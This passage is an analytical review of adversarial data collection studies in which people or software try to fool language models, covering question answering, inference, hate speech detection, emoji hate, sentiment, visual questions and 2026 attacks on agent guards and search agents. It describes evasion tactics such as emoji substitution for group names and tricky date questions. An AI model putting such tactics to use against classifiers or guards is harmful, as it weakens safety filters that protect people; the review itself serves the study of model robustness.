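A model can learn a lot about a passage that way without getting better at inference. For example, if the passage is a short biography that gives a person's years of birth and death, writers will soon try hypotheses about the person's age at death, since the model has to subtract to judge them. After a few rounds, the training data contain the correct age several times, and the model can recognise a true statement about it without subtracting. The next writer finds the model harder to fool, but the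 old weakness may reappear with a different biography.

The expert-written test doesn't show how much of the improvement was of this kind. Kiela gives the chance to create a wide-coverage test set as one reason for choosing only ten passages, which suggests that the test hypotheses are about those passages too. If so, the 26% reduction in errors shows that the model could handle new hypotheses by different authors, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on new passages.

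The small gain in round 3 of Adversarial NLI did not extend beyond Wikipedia text, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on new passages than Wallace and colleagues found. An extension of their study could test this by giving both groups of writers ten new passages after round 20 and checking whether the updated model is still harder to fool than the fixed one.

Learning the passages would be good enough for some uses, such as a company's model that answers questions about one set of rules. But the result can't be carried over to a model that has to handle any text people give it.

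### Stopping at round 20

The organisers stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data (held-out examples used to track training) had begun to level off. Gains shrank in the last few rounds, but those rounds can't show where the fooling rate would have settled, or whether writers would eventually have found a new family of attacks and pushed it up again. A few noisy rounds can also look like the start of a plateau.

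Kiela says the number of passages was kept small partly to afford many rounds and partly to have "some hope of achieving saturation", so the levelling off was intended. The phrase "in the limit" in the paper's title therefore refers to a very small domain, with 11,000 hypotheses per condition. Adversarial NLI collected about 15 times as many over its three rounds, and nothing in its results suggests that successful attacks were close to running out. The point at which results began to level off in the 20-round study tells us little about when to expect a plateau on open-ended text.

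### Later studies with a control

As of 2026, no later study appears to have repeated this design with human writers, although one may exist outside the usual research literature. Recent multi-round work with a fixed comparison uses software-generated attacks, which are much cheaper to collect.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) retrains a guard, a model that screens the actions an AI agent proposes, over ten rounds. In each round, software turns 100 threat scenarios into 400 requests and adds 100 harmless ones. The study compares an evolving archive of training examples (1,504 accepted records in total) with a fixed one (1,590). The control is therefore a fixed set of attacks instead of a fixed model. This comparison can test whether fresh attacks are better training material than old ones, but it doesn't measure how often new attacks on each guard succeed, because the evaluation uses the same saved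 proposals throughout.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) comes closer to the fixed condition. It tests search agents, AI systems that look for information online before answering, against software that revises its pool of attack strategies each round. The organisers turned the initial pool into defensive guidance for the agents and kept that guidance unchanged for three rounds. Both models tested were less accurate under the attacks of rounds 2 and 3 than under those of round 1. In a further experiment, the organisers ran each round's attacker against each round's defender, which is possible because software attackers can be saved and reused. The round 3 attacker reduced all three defenders' accuracy more than the round 1 attacker did.

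So a fixed defence became easier to beat when the attacker could build on its earlier work, whereas the people attacking Wallace and colleagues' fixed model did about as well at the end as at the start. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but turnover among the writers may partly explain the difference. A newcomer in round 15 had to discover the model's weaknesses from scratch, while a stable team that shared its notes might have fooled the fixed model more and more often. Such a team would also be a harder test for the updated model, and the 20-round study doesn't show whether retraining would have stopped the team from fooling that model more often over time.

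## AdversarialQA and the retrained question-answering models

AdversarialQA contains 36,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool three separate question-answering models. Their attempts succeeded 59.4% of the time against the first model, 47.1% against the second and 44.0% against the third. This fall mainly reflects stronger base models, because all three were trained only on SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages, and none was retrained on the crowdworkers' questions. The effect of retraining became visible only in a later trial, where people attacked RoBERTa models trained with and without AdversarialQA.

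### Three base models, one training set

The three collections in *Beat the AI* targeted, in order, BiDAF (a recurrent network that predates BERT), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. The table gives statistics for each collection. Its last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the fooling rate by the share of questions that people could answer.

| Target model | Exact answers on SQuAD | Fooling rate | Mean seconds per task | Answerable by people | Fooling and answerable (estimate) |
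|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 65.5% | 59.4% | 551.8 | 87.95% | 52% |
| BERT | 82.7% | 47.1% | 722.4 | 85.41% | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 44.0% | 686.4 | 82.63% | 36% |

The organisers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other crowdworkers gave an answer matching the writer's. They checked only the development and test questions, so the estimate depends on the training questions being equally answerable. It also counts a valid question as a failure if all three people found it too hard, which the organisers accept will sometimes happen.

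The questions became harder for people as well as models. After the organisers discarded the unanswerable ones, a randomly chosen person's word-overlap score on the test questions was 78.5 for the BiDAF set, 76.9 for the BERT set and 73.7 for the RoBERTa set. Some of the successes against RoBERTa therefore came from questions that many people would also get wrong.

Each task asked for up to five successful questions, so the task times don't show how long it took to fool a model once. If every writer had supplied all five, each success would have taken about 110 seconds against BiDAF, 144 against BERT and 137 against RoBERTa. Writers could submit fewer, so the true figures are higher. Tasks against RoBERTa were slightly quicker than those against BERT, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. The writers may have become faster or submitted fewer questions per task.

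RoBERTa made 62% fewer errors than BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD questions, but its fooling rate was only 26% lower. One reason is that the question writers could change their approach. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 11% of those written against BiDAF required a comparison, such as which of two people was elected earlier. The share was 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa, probably because comparisons no longer fooled the models as often.

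### What a new random seed repairs

*Beat the AI* also includes an experiment that helps interpret scores on saved test sets. The organisers retrained each target model ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested the new copies on the questions that had fooled the original.

The original models scored zero on the development questions by design. On average, new copies of BiDAF answered 10.7% of them exactly right, new copies of BERT 19.7%, and new copies of RoBERTa 15.7%. The copies had not been trained on the writers' questions, so the original models had failed the questions that the copies got right because of chance variation in training.

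Requiring an exact answer is also stricter than the rule the organisers used during collection, when the model won if its answer scored above 40% on F1, a measure of word overlap. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. "New York" and "New York City" share two words and have five in total, so their F1 is 4/5, or 80%. Under this looser rule, the new copies would have won on more questions than the exact-answer figures suggest.

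The next table compares the effect of a new seed with the effect of adversarial training data. It gives the percentage of exact answers on test questions that people wrote to fool the same type of model.

| Model | Original copy | New seed, same data | SQuAD plus questions written against it | SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
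| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 41.6 |

RoBERTa trained on questions written to fool it corrects about 35% of the original model's failures. Retraining with a new seed alone corrects 16%, so the new data account for only about 19 points. For BiDAF, nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from retraining itself. The gain for BERT is less certain because *Beat the AI* gives a higher score for SQuAD training, 24.4%, in a separate comparison, which would make the gain 19 points instead of 25.

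RoBERTa also gained nearly as much from training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, as from questions written against RoBERTa itself. Adding the BiDAF questions raised its score on the RoBERTa test set to 31.9%, compared with 34.7% for the RoBERTa questions. RoBERTa didn't get worse at ordinary questions, as its SQuAD score stayed between 73% and 74%.

A new seed should matter much less when people write new questions to fool the reseeded model, because that model avoids some of the old mistakes but makes new ones that the writers can find. The organisers didn't have people attack the reseeded models, so this is untested.

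### A fresh attack on four RoBERTa models

The follow-up, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, put retrained models in front of new writers. This is the trial, mentioned earlier, in which the organisers assigned writers to models at random and capped each at 50 questions. All four models used RoBERTa and differed in their training:

- SQuAD only, about 88,000 questions.
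- SQuAD and the 30,000 training questions from AdversarialQA.
- The same human questions, after a first stage of training on about 315,000 synthetic questions.
- The same again, with about 1.5 million more synthetic questions in the first stage, on Wikipedia passages from outside SQuAD.

To make the synthetic questions, the organisers trained BART, a text-generating model, on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions. Another model picked out likely answers in a passage, and BART wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then tried each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the organisers kept that answer. If fewer did but at least two of the six agreed, the organisers replaced the intended answer with the one those models gave. They dropped questions on which no two models agreed.

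The writers received $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each confirmed success. None of the models had seen the passages in training. An expert checked every apparent success. The organisers didn't check the other questions, because all 50 questions in a sample that the models had answered correctly were valid.

| Training data | Writers | Questions | Validated rate, pooled | Validated rate, average over writers | Seconds per question | Seconds per fooling question |
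|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% | 97.4 | 455 |
| + AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% | 95.9 | 619 |
| + synthetic | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 112.6 | 1,681 |
| + extended synthetic | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 85.2 | 926 |

The first two rows provide the control group that Adversarial NLI lacked. In the pooled figures, adding AdversarialQA to the training data lowered the model's fooling rate by 28%. The passages were new, so the drop can't have come from the model learning facts about particular texts, as it could have in the 20-round study.

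The SQuAD-only model also shows how much working conditions matter. It has the same base model and training data as the RoBERTa target in AdversarialQA, yet its validated rate was 21.4%, against an estimated 36% in the earlier collection. The earlier writers couldn't submit until they had beaten the model a certain number of times, while those in the trial could submit failed questions and still receive the base pay. The methods of checking also differed. Comparing the earlier 44.0% with the later 15.5% would overstate the effect of retraining, because most of the drop came from the change of set-up.

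### Why the human data help less in the per-writer average

The gain from AdversarialQA is 5.9 points (28% in relative terms) in the pooled rate, but 3.1 points (15%) when averaged over writers. The two measures differ when people who write more, and so count for more in the pooled rate, are more or less successful than the rest.

Writers who asked more questions must have fooled the model trained with AdversarialQA less often than the others did. For example, suppose half the writers asked 30 questions each and fooled the model on 13.4% of them, while the other half asked 10 each and fooled it on 21.8%. The pooled rate would be 15.5% and the average over writers 17.6%, as in the table. Against the SQuAD-only model, writers who asked more questions did slightly better than the others, so its average is a little below its pooled rate. Averaging over writers therefore narrows the gap between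 the two models' fooling rates.

The productive writers may have been hurrying to collect the base pay, or they may have been less skilled. Since each model had only 30 to 40 writers, more of these productive writers may have worked with one model by chance. The average is the safer figure, although it counts a writer who asked only five questions as much as any other.

Neither figure firmly establishes a gain from human data. If all questions were independent, the pooled difference of 5.9 points would have a standard error of about 2 points. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions by the same writer, that rises to about 3.5. The 3.1-point difference in the averages would have a standard error of about 2 points if all writers were equally skilled, and differences in skill make it larger. AdversarialQA probably made the model harder to fool, but a trial of this size can't rule out that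 it made no difference.

### The larger gain from synthetic questions

Adding the first set of synthetic questions halved the fooling rate averaged over writers, from 17.6% to 8.8%, and cut the pooled rate by more than half. The drop in the average is unlikely to be due to chance. If the writers were equally skilled, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. Even if differences between writers doubled the standard error, the drop would still be more than two and a half times as large.

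Why the synthetic questions helped so much is less clear. BART had been trained on AdversarialQA, so its questions may have applied the writers' tricks to many more passages. But the model also received several times as much training data, and the answers were based on the combined predictions of six models. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed writers to attack a model trained on the same number of synthetic questions from a generator trained only on SQuAD.

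The extended version was trained on far more synthetic data, but its pooled fooling rate was 2.5 points higher. That difference is less than twice the standard error, even if the questions are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence that the extra data did harm. The same uncertainty weakens the earlier example of live writers distinguishing two models with almost equal saved-test scores. The writers also attacked only one trained copy of each version. The reseeding experiment shows that copies can fail on different questions, and nobody measured how much their live fooling rates vary.

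Saved tests rank the first three models in the same order as the live attack, but the sizes of the gains differ greatly. On the test questions collected against RoBERTa, adding AdversarialQA raised the share of exact answers from 15.8% to 41.7%, and adding synthetic questions raised it only to 46.7%. Errors fell by 31% in the first step and 9% in the second, while the average fooling rate in the live attack fell by 15% and then 50%. The follow-up concludes that saved tests may underestimate gains in robustness. That fits the result for synthetic questions, but for the human-written questions in AdversarialQA, the saved test showed the larger gain.

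The best model looks even stronger when measured by time per success. Writers spent 112.6 seconds on each question against it and 95.9 against the model trained on human data alone. A success therefore took 2.7 times as long, while the number of tries per success rose by a factor of 2.3, from 6.5 to 15. Writers worked faster against the extended version than against any other model, which cut the time per success to about 15 minutes. At the trial's rates of pay, a confirmed success cost about $1.80 against the model trained with AdversarialQA and $3.50 against the best model, excluding the cost of checking. The 820 questions written against the best model produced only about 55 successes.

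### Linguists attack the model in 2022

Crowdworkers paid 20 cents a question may miss weaknesses that specialists would find. A 2022 competition let specialists look for them. Under the rules in DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions. Teams could practise as much as they liked against the same model beforehand, and the team with the highest fooling rate after expert validation would win.

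The target appears in the rules only as the "current best QA model". Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, identify it as a state-of-the-art model that Max Bartolo and colleagues published in 2021, and say that it stayed unchanged throughout. It was probably one of the models from the synthetic-data project, which trained both RoBERTa models and versions of ELECTRA, another pretrained network. It was not necessarily the RoBERTa model that crowdworkers fooled on 6.7% of their questions.

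*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the leading team, from the University of Texas at Austin, fooled the model on 62% of its questions before validation. The abstract in the published proceedings (*Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*, edited by Bartolo, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) still describes the team's first place as "pending validation". No validated rate seems to have appeared, so the 62% shouldn't be compared directly with the crowdworkers' validated figures.

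A strict validator might have rejected some of the successes. For example, one question asks which nine composers Aaron Copland was excited to be close to in Paris. The team's answer includes Webern, Berg and Bartók, but the passage says only that these three "also impressed him". Even so, rejecting half of the 62 successes would still leave a rate of 31%, and the validator would have had to reject 55 to bring it down to about 7%. The linguists almost certainly fooled their target far more often than crowdworkers had fooled the best model in the trial.

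Before the competition, members of the team tested a long list of linguistic and reasoning problems on the model, recorded how often each fooled it, and chose the best ones to use. Most didn't work well, and only a few consistently succeeded more than half the time. One of those few was asking about time. In one passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moves to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted it on June 13, 1935. The model picked the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

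The team also skipped passages that offered few chances to fool the model and wrote several questions about promising ones. This raises the fooling rate without any change in the model. Up to about ten people worked on a question together, and Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups did better.

### More successes, but no faster

Romero Diaz and colleagues, three people with postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, entered the same competition and timed their work. The interface recorded that they had fooled the model on 47 of 100 questions. They attributed 2 of these to their own mistakes in marking answers, and found 10 other questions that the model had answered wrongly but the software had scored as correct.

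These 10 mostly came from the 40% overlap rule. When asked when a walkway is open only to pedestrians, the model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm". The right answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST". The closing times differ, but the answers share enough words for the rule to count the model's as correct. By the team's own count, the fooling rate before validation was therefore 55%. The crowdworkers' trial also ran on Dynabench, so the same rule could have left some of their successes uncounted.

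When members of the team worked alone, they fooled the model on 21 of 49 questions, excluding those the software had missed. Each success took about 1,537 seconds, close to the 1,681 seconds that crowdworkers had needed against the best model in the trial. The linguists succeeded more than six times as often per question, but they spent about 11 minutes on each one, compared with less than 2 for the crowdworkers. Pairs needed 2,778 seconds of combined labour per success, and groups of three needed 4,424. These figures don't support the Texas team's impression that more people help, although the three-person sessions covered only 14 questions.

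The model looks weaker against specialists than against crowdworkers when measured by fooling rate, but the two groups found it about equally hard to fool when measured by working time. The similar times don't mean that the groups were equally effective, since the linguists' successes hadn't been validated and the two groups may have faced different models.

Practice probably helped too. In the sessions where one person worked alone, the success rate rose from zero to 44%, 50% and 61%, even though the model never changed. In the crowdworkers' trial, the limit of 50 questions gave the writers less chance to learn, so their low success rates may partly reflect how little they knew about the model.

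We can't tell from the competition whether retraining helped against specialists, because no team attacked a model trained only on SQuAD, which leaves no baseline for the linguists' 62% fooling rate. In another track, teams submitted 10,000 training examples each, and the organisers planned to train new ELECTRA models on them. Under the rules, those models would be tested on questions saved from the first track, with no new attack by the linguists.

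## Hate speech and other Dynabench tasks

Kiela and colleagues put four tasks on the Dynabench web platform: question answering, inference, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Hate speech detection has the most rounds, with four on ordinary text and three on emoji. The fooling rate fell from 54.7% to 27.7% over the four text rounds. After round 2, however, the models improved only on harmless text and still missed about a third of the hateful entries.

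### One fooling rate for each task

Besides the label probabilities, Dynabench can show writers which words most influenced the model's answer. Researchers can open a task to anyone who visits the site or bring in crowdworkers. Kiela and colleagues reported these figures in 2021:

| Task | Validated fooling rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
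| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

The table gives one rate per task, so it can't show a trend. For two tasks, the rate doesn't seem to cover all the examples listed. The inference total includes the 169,265 examples of Adversarial NLI, where the validated rate was 9.52%. That leaves 1,029 new examples, and 342 successes among them would give the table's 33.24%. AdversarialQA accounts for 36,000 of the question-answering examples. That leaves 406, and 137 successes among them would give the table's 33.74%. Both rates therefore almost certainly come from the first attempts in new rounds.

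If so, the models in those rounds were not especially hard to fool. The question-answering target was RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. In the later controlled trial, crowdworkers fooled a model trained the same way on 15.5% of their questions. One likely reason for the gap is that the attackers were different. Kiela and colleagues wanted expert linguists to use the site and expected them to fool models much more often than crowdworkers did.

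The hate speech figure is harder to explain, because *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports an overall fooling rate of 36.6% for the same 41,255 entries, and neither paper explains the difference. The round-by-round figures below come from Vidgen and colleagues.

A fourth round of inference and a second round of question answering were under way in 2021. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that ranked models on the site. It still scored inference models on the three Adversarial NLI rounds and question-answering models on the first round. Hate speech, which continued with the emoji rounds, is the clearest case of a Dynabench task with later published rounds.

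### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 people, trained them and paid them £16 an hour. Ten worked for 12 weeks and ten joined for the last four. They wrote short texts, hateful or harmless, that they expected the model to label wrongly. The researchers defined hate as abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation.

The target model in every round was the smaller version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters. For round 1, the organisers trained it on 468,928 entries, 22% of them hateful or toxic, from 11 existing datasets. After each round, they trained a new model on the old data and the new entries. Adversarial NLI changed its base model between rounds 1 and 2, so the hate speech series gives a cleaner comparison across rounds in this respect.

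The table separates the two kinds of error. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of all entries that the model labeled hateful.

| Round | Entries | Fooling rate | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | All entries labeled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | 56% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 55% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 43% |
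| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 46% |

In their text, Vidgen and colleagues give the two error rates the other way round for rounds 1 and 4, so that the first model misses 64.6% of hate and the last misses 23.7%. The numbers of entries show that their table is right. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful entries and 3,960 harmless ones. With the table's labels, the overall rate is

(7,197 × 49.2% + 3,960 × 64.6%) / 11,157 = 54.7%

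which matches the published total. With the labels swapped, it would be 59.1%. This check doesn't work for round 4, which had 5,076 entries of each kind, so that either order gives 27.7%. But the paper also breaks hateful entries down by type, and averaging those rates by number of entries gives 31.8%, close to the table's figure for missed hate.

The order given in the text makes it look as if the round 4 model missed less hate than any earlier model, when it actually missed slightly more than the round 2 model.

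Between rounds 1 and 2, the share of hateful entries the model missed fell by 19.5 points, and the share of harmless entries it flagged as hateful fell by 25.7 points. The first model was a very weak baseline that did worse than chance and flagged harmless entries more often than hateful ones. From round 2 to round 4, the overall error rate fell by another 6.6 points. False alarms dropped from 38.9% to 23.7%, which lowered the overall rate by about 7.6 points because harmless entries made up half the data, while a rise in missed hate raised it by 1 point.

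Part of this change arose because the model became less likely to label entries hateful. The round 2 model applied the label to 55% of entries and the round 3 model to 43%, although about half were hateful in both rounds. A model that flags fewer entries will raise fewer false alarms and miss more hate, even if it is no better at telling hateful entries from non-hateful ones. But false alarms fell by 18 points while missed hate rose by only 5, so the round 3 model was probably also better at telling them apart.

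Results were similar on HateCheck, an outside test of 3,728 short entries, about two-thirds of them hateful, built to expose particular model weaknesses. The round 2 model correctly labeled 91% of the hateful entries and 67% of the harmless ones. The round 4 model correctly labeled 95% and 93%, so most of the gain was again on harmless text. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test isn't fully independent, because the list of attack types they gave writers in round 2 overlaps with the weaknesses HateCheck covers.

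### More subtle hostility in the later rounds

Writers may have moved to kinds of hate that are harder to detect, which could explain the lack of progress on hateful entries. From round 2, writers labeled each hateful entry by type. Derogation is an open attack or insult, while animosity expresses hostility indirectly. The other types are dehumanising language, threats, and support for hateful people or events. The table gives each type's share of hateful entries, followed by the rate at which the model missed it.

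| Type | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | 71%, missed 28.7% | 64%, missed 29.2% | 62%, missed 26.9% |
| Animosity | 15%, missed 40.1% | 24%, missed 53.8% | 29%, missed 44.5% |
| Dehumanising | 5%, missed 25.5% | 6%, missed 27.9% | 7%, missed 21.1% |
| Threatening | 8%, missed 18.4% | 3%, missed 17.7% | 2%, missed 18.3% |
| Support | 1%, missed 53.8% | 2%, missed 59.6% | 1%, missed 49.2% |
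| All hateful entries | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| All, with round 2's mix | 29.7% | 32.2% | 28.8% |

The last row shows what the rates would have been if writers had kept to the mix of round 2. It multiplies each type's rate by that type's share in round 2 and adds up the results. For round 4:

0.713 × 26.9 + 0.151 × 44.5 + 0.052 × 21.1 + 0.075 × 18.3 + 0.008 × 49.2 = 28.8

The increase in animosity therefore added about 3 points to the rate of missed hate in each of the last two rounds. Without it, the model would have missed 28.8% of hateful text in round 4, compared with 29.7% in round 2, a difference of about one standard error. Even after this adjustment, retraining on two more rounds of data produced no clear improvement on hateful text.

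The model showed some sign of progress between rounds 3 and 4. With the mix held constant, the share of hate it missed fell by more than 3 percentage points, and for animosity alone it fell from 53.8% to 44.5%, on more than 1,200 entries per round. The model had missed more hate in round 3 than in round 2, and the improvement in round 4 seems to have cancelled out that increase.

The fooling rate for threats stayed at about 18% throughout. Writers produced only 82 threatening entries in round 4, so that round's rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the true rate could have risen or fallen modestly. In any case, the model already caught most threats, and writers used them less and less.

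The adjustment is based on the assumption that animosity was no harder to detect in round 4 than in round 2, which may be wrong because the writers were drawing on different material by then. It also can't be applied to false alarms, where nearly all the improvement took place, because harmless entries have no types.

### What else changed between rounds

In round 1, writers used their own ideas and watched how the model responded. In round 2, the organisers gave them a list of attack types taken from earlier research, 10 for hateful entries and 12 for harmless ones. Writers could hide hate in a rhetorical question, a misspelling or a sentence full of positive words. They could provoke a false alarm by swearing without insulting anyone, quoting someone else's hate to reject it, or using "black" to describe a cat.

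The harmless entries in round 2 were partly built from a list of known triggers for false alarms. From round 3, writers looked for real hateful content online and adapted it. In round 4, each writer also focused on one group, reading forums hostile to that group and looking for neutral discussions of it that might confuse the model. If the neutral discussions in later rounds contained fewer known triggers than the round 2 entries, false alarms would have fallen without any change in the model.

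In round 3, the organisers also banned writers from reusing a successful sentence pattern with one group after another. Some writers had done this in round 2, partly to raise their success rate, so the ban probably removed some easy successes from the count.

From round 2, writers also produced half the entries without seeing the model's response, so they couldn't try again when an entry failed to fool it. These entries were small edits of existing ones that reversed the correct label. For example, a writer could turn an attack on a minority into a complaint about the local council.

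The published rates seem to include these edits. Weighting the four rounds' rates by all entries gives an average of 36.6%, exactly the overall figure that Vidgen and colleagues report. Counting only the original entries in rounds 2 to 4 would give 40.5%. Round 1's rate therefore covers only live attacks, while the later rates cover live attacks and blind edits in equal numbers. If the edits in round 2 fooled the model 25% of the time, for example, the live attacks would have succeeded about 44% of the time, and the drop from round 1 would be 11 points instead of 20. The published table doesn't separate the two, so the size of the drop in live attacks is unknown.

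The last retraining also used very little new data. The organisers tried giving each round's new entries different weights and kept whichever worked best on development data. For the round 3 model, they counted each round 2 entry 100 times. For the round 4 model, they counted each round 3 entry only once, which made the new entries about 0.6% of the training data. Heavier weights, up to 200, did no better on the development data. The round 4 model was therefore trained on almost the same data as the round 3 model, so it isn't surprising that people fooled the two equally often.

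### Were the writers getting better?

Vidgen and colleagues argue that the fooling rate may understate the model's improvement. They say the writers gained experience and entered increasingly difficult content, so a constant rate would mean that the model had improved enough to offset the added difficulty. As evidence, they cite models' generally lower scores on the test sets saved from later rounds. Validators also agreed with each other less in later rounds, which is consistent with more difficult entries.

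These test sets are more useful than those of Adversarial NLI because they include failed attacks as well as successful ones. About half of each set also comes from writers whose work the organisers kept out of training. The table gives macro-F1 over the two labels, in percent.

| Target model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
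| Round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

One unchanged model's scores across its row show whether the entries got harder. They got slightly harder for the round 2 model. But the round 1 model scored better on rounds 3 and 4 than on round 2, so the real-world material was easier for it than the entries based on the list of attack types. The evidence that writers kept producing harder content is therefore mixed. The ten people who joined for the last four weeks would also have lowered the group's average experience.

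Comparing different models on the same round's entries gives better support for retraining. People wrote the round 4 entries to fool the round 4 model, which should put that model at a disadvantage. It still scored 76.0 on them, while the round 1 and round 2 models scored 60.9. If the organisers had never retrained the model after round 1, the round 4 writers would probably have fooled it far more often.

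Nearly all of this gain came from adding the round 2 entries, which raised the round 4 score by 14 points. The round 1 entries did not improve the model's score on either of the last two test sets, and lowered it on round 3. The round 2 entries were the first to include the paired edits, which may have taught the model that naming a group isn't in itself hateful. This would also fit the large fall in false alarms.

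The same table allows a rough breakdown of the 20-point drop between rounds 1 and 2. Judging by its score, the round 1 model would have made mistakes on about 45% of the round 2 entries, while the new model made mistakes on 34%. This suggests that about 11 points of the drop came from the better model and 9 from a change in the entries. The split is uncertain because people who could see the old model's responses would have fooled it more than 45% of the time.

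### Emoji hate speech

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the series with three more rounds in May and June 2021, reported in *Hatemoji*. They asked ten trained writers to fool the model with text containing at least one emoji. They ran one round a week, with about 1,000 original entries in each, and retrained the model between rounds. The first target was a DeBERTa model (a newer type of network than RoBERTa) that Ma and colleagues had trained on all the earlier hate speech data.

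The fooling rate, calculated here on original entries only, was over 60% in the first emoji round, 35 percentage points higher than in the last text round. It fell by 24 points after the first retraining and by 1 point after the next. Kirk and colleagues show the exact rates only in a chart, but if the rate in the last text round was 27.7%, the rates in the three emoji rounds were about 63%, 39% and 38%.

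After four rounds, the organisers had retrained the model on some 40,000 entries, but the fooling rate jumped to 63% when writers began using emoji. That was higher than any rate against the original model in 2020. The model had seen few emoji in training, and writers found that they could use them to replace the name of a group or a letter in a slur. The switch from RoBERTa to DeBERTa is unlikely to have caused the jump, since DeBERTa generally performs better. On a separate set of simple test sentences, the model recognised only 33% of the hateful ones in which an emoji stood for the group.

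After one round of retraining, that figure rose to 83%. Accuracy on the saved emoji test sets rose from 58.5% to 75.7%, while the score on text without emoji hardly changed. This took about 2,000 entries, half of them paired edits. With about 1,000 original entries per round, a 24-point fall in the fooling rate is more than ten times its standard error. The network stayed the same, and only a week separated the rounds, so retraining is by far the most likely cause.

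Further retraining produced no measurable improvement. A 1-point fall could be due to chance, and the models trained on two and three emoji rounds scored 75.9% and 74.4% on the saved sets, though no one attacked the three-round model.

As in the text rounds, writers changed tactics when the old ones stopped working. By the third emoji round they had turned to irony, satire and mockery. Animosity grew from 7% of hateful entries to 22% and then 28%. The increase between the last two rounds was too small to explain much of why the fooling rate stopped falling. If animosity was harder to detect than other hate by the same margin as in the last text round, the extra 6 points would have raised the overall fooling rate by only about half a point.

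### Sentiment: only one attack by people

The sentiment task has no series of fooling rates, even though its data came in numbered rounds. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes 121,634 sentences that people judged positive, negative or neutral. *Emotions are Subtle* (2021), a later paper that uses the data, explains that writers attacked a model only in the second round.

For the first round, the organisers trained RoBERTa on five collections of reviews and other opinionated sentences, and used it to find existing sentences that looked difficult. Five crowdworkers then checked each sentence. Nobody tried to fool the model in this round, so it has no fooling rate. The organisers then trained a second model on the original collections and the round 1 sentences, and crowdworkers on Dynabench tried to fool it.

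There is therefore no earlier rate to compare with the 35.00% in the cross-task table. That figure may include attempts from a third round, which the table counts but Potts and colleagues do not describe. The table lists 19,975 examples for this task, far fewer than the full dataset, probably because it leaves out the sentences the first model picked.

In the sentiment project, some writers edited a real review sentence until the model got it wrong, while others wrote from scratch. Kiela and colleagues found that the edited sentences were more varied in language. That is a reason to prefer them as training data, but nobody attacked a model trained on either kind alone, so it isn't known which would make a model harder to fool.

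### Questions about images

In visual question answering, retraining over several rounds produced no lasting fall in the fooling rate. For *Adversarial VQA* (2021), Li, Lei and colleagues ran three rounds on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rather than on Dynabench. Crowdworkers saw an image and had up to five tries to ask a question about it that the model would answer wrongly. They judged the model's answers themselves, and nine other people then answered each question that had apparently fooled it.

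The organisers used the same three models throughout (LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER, all pretrained on images and text) and picked one at random for each question. They retrained all three after each round. Rounds 1 and 2 also drew different images from the same web collection, so this comparison holds more steady than most. Li and colleagues report the following:

| Round | Fooling rate | Validated fooling rate | Mean tries | Mean seconds per verified example | Questions per image |
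|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 35.2% | 1.6 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 56.1% | 49.0% | 1.5 | 54.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 50.7% | 34.4% | 1.6 | 57.3 | 7.2 |

After the first retraining, people fooled the models more often and in less time. Some of the reported rates differ slightly from those implied by the paper's counts. Its totals give an unvalidated rate of 53.7% in round 2, and its number of verified questions gives a validated rate of about 42% in round 1. The rate rises from round 1 to round 2 whichever figures are used. The number of questions per image also suggests a rise, since three people worked on each image and each stopped after a success.

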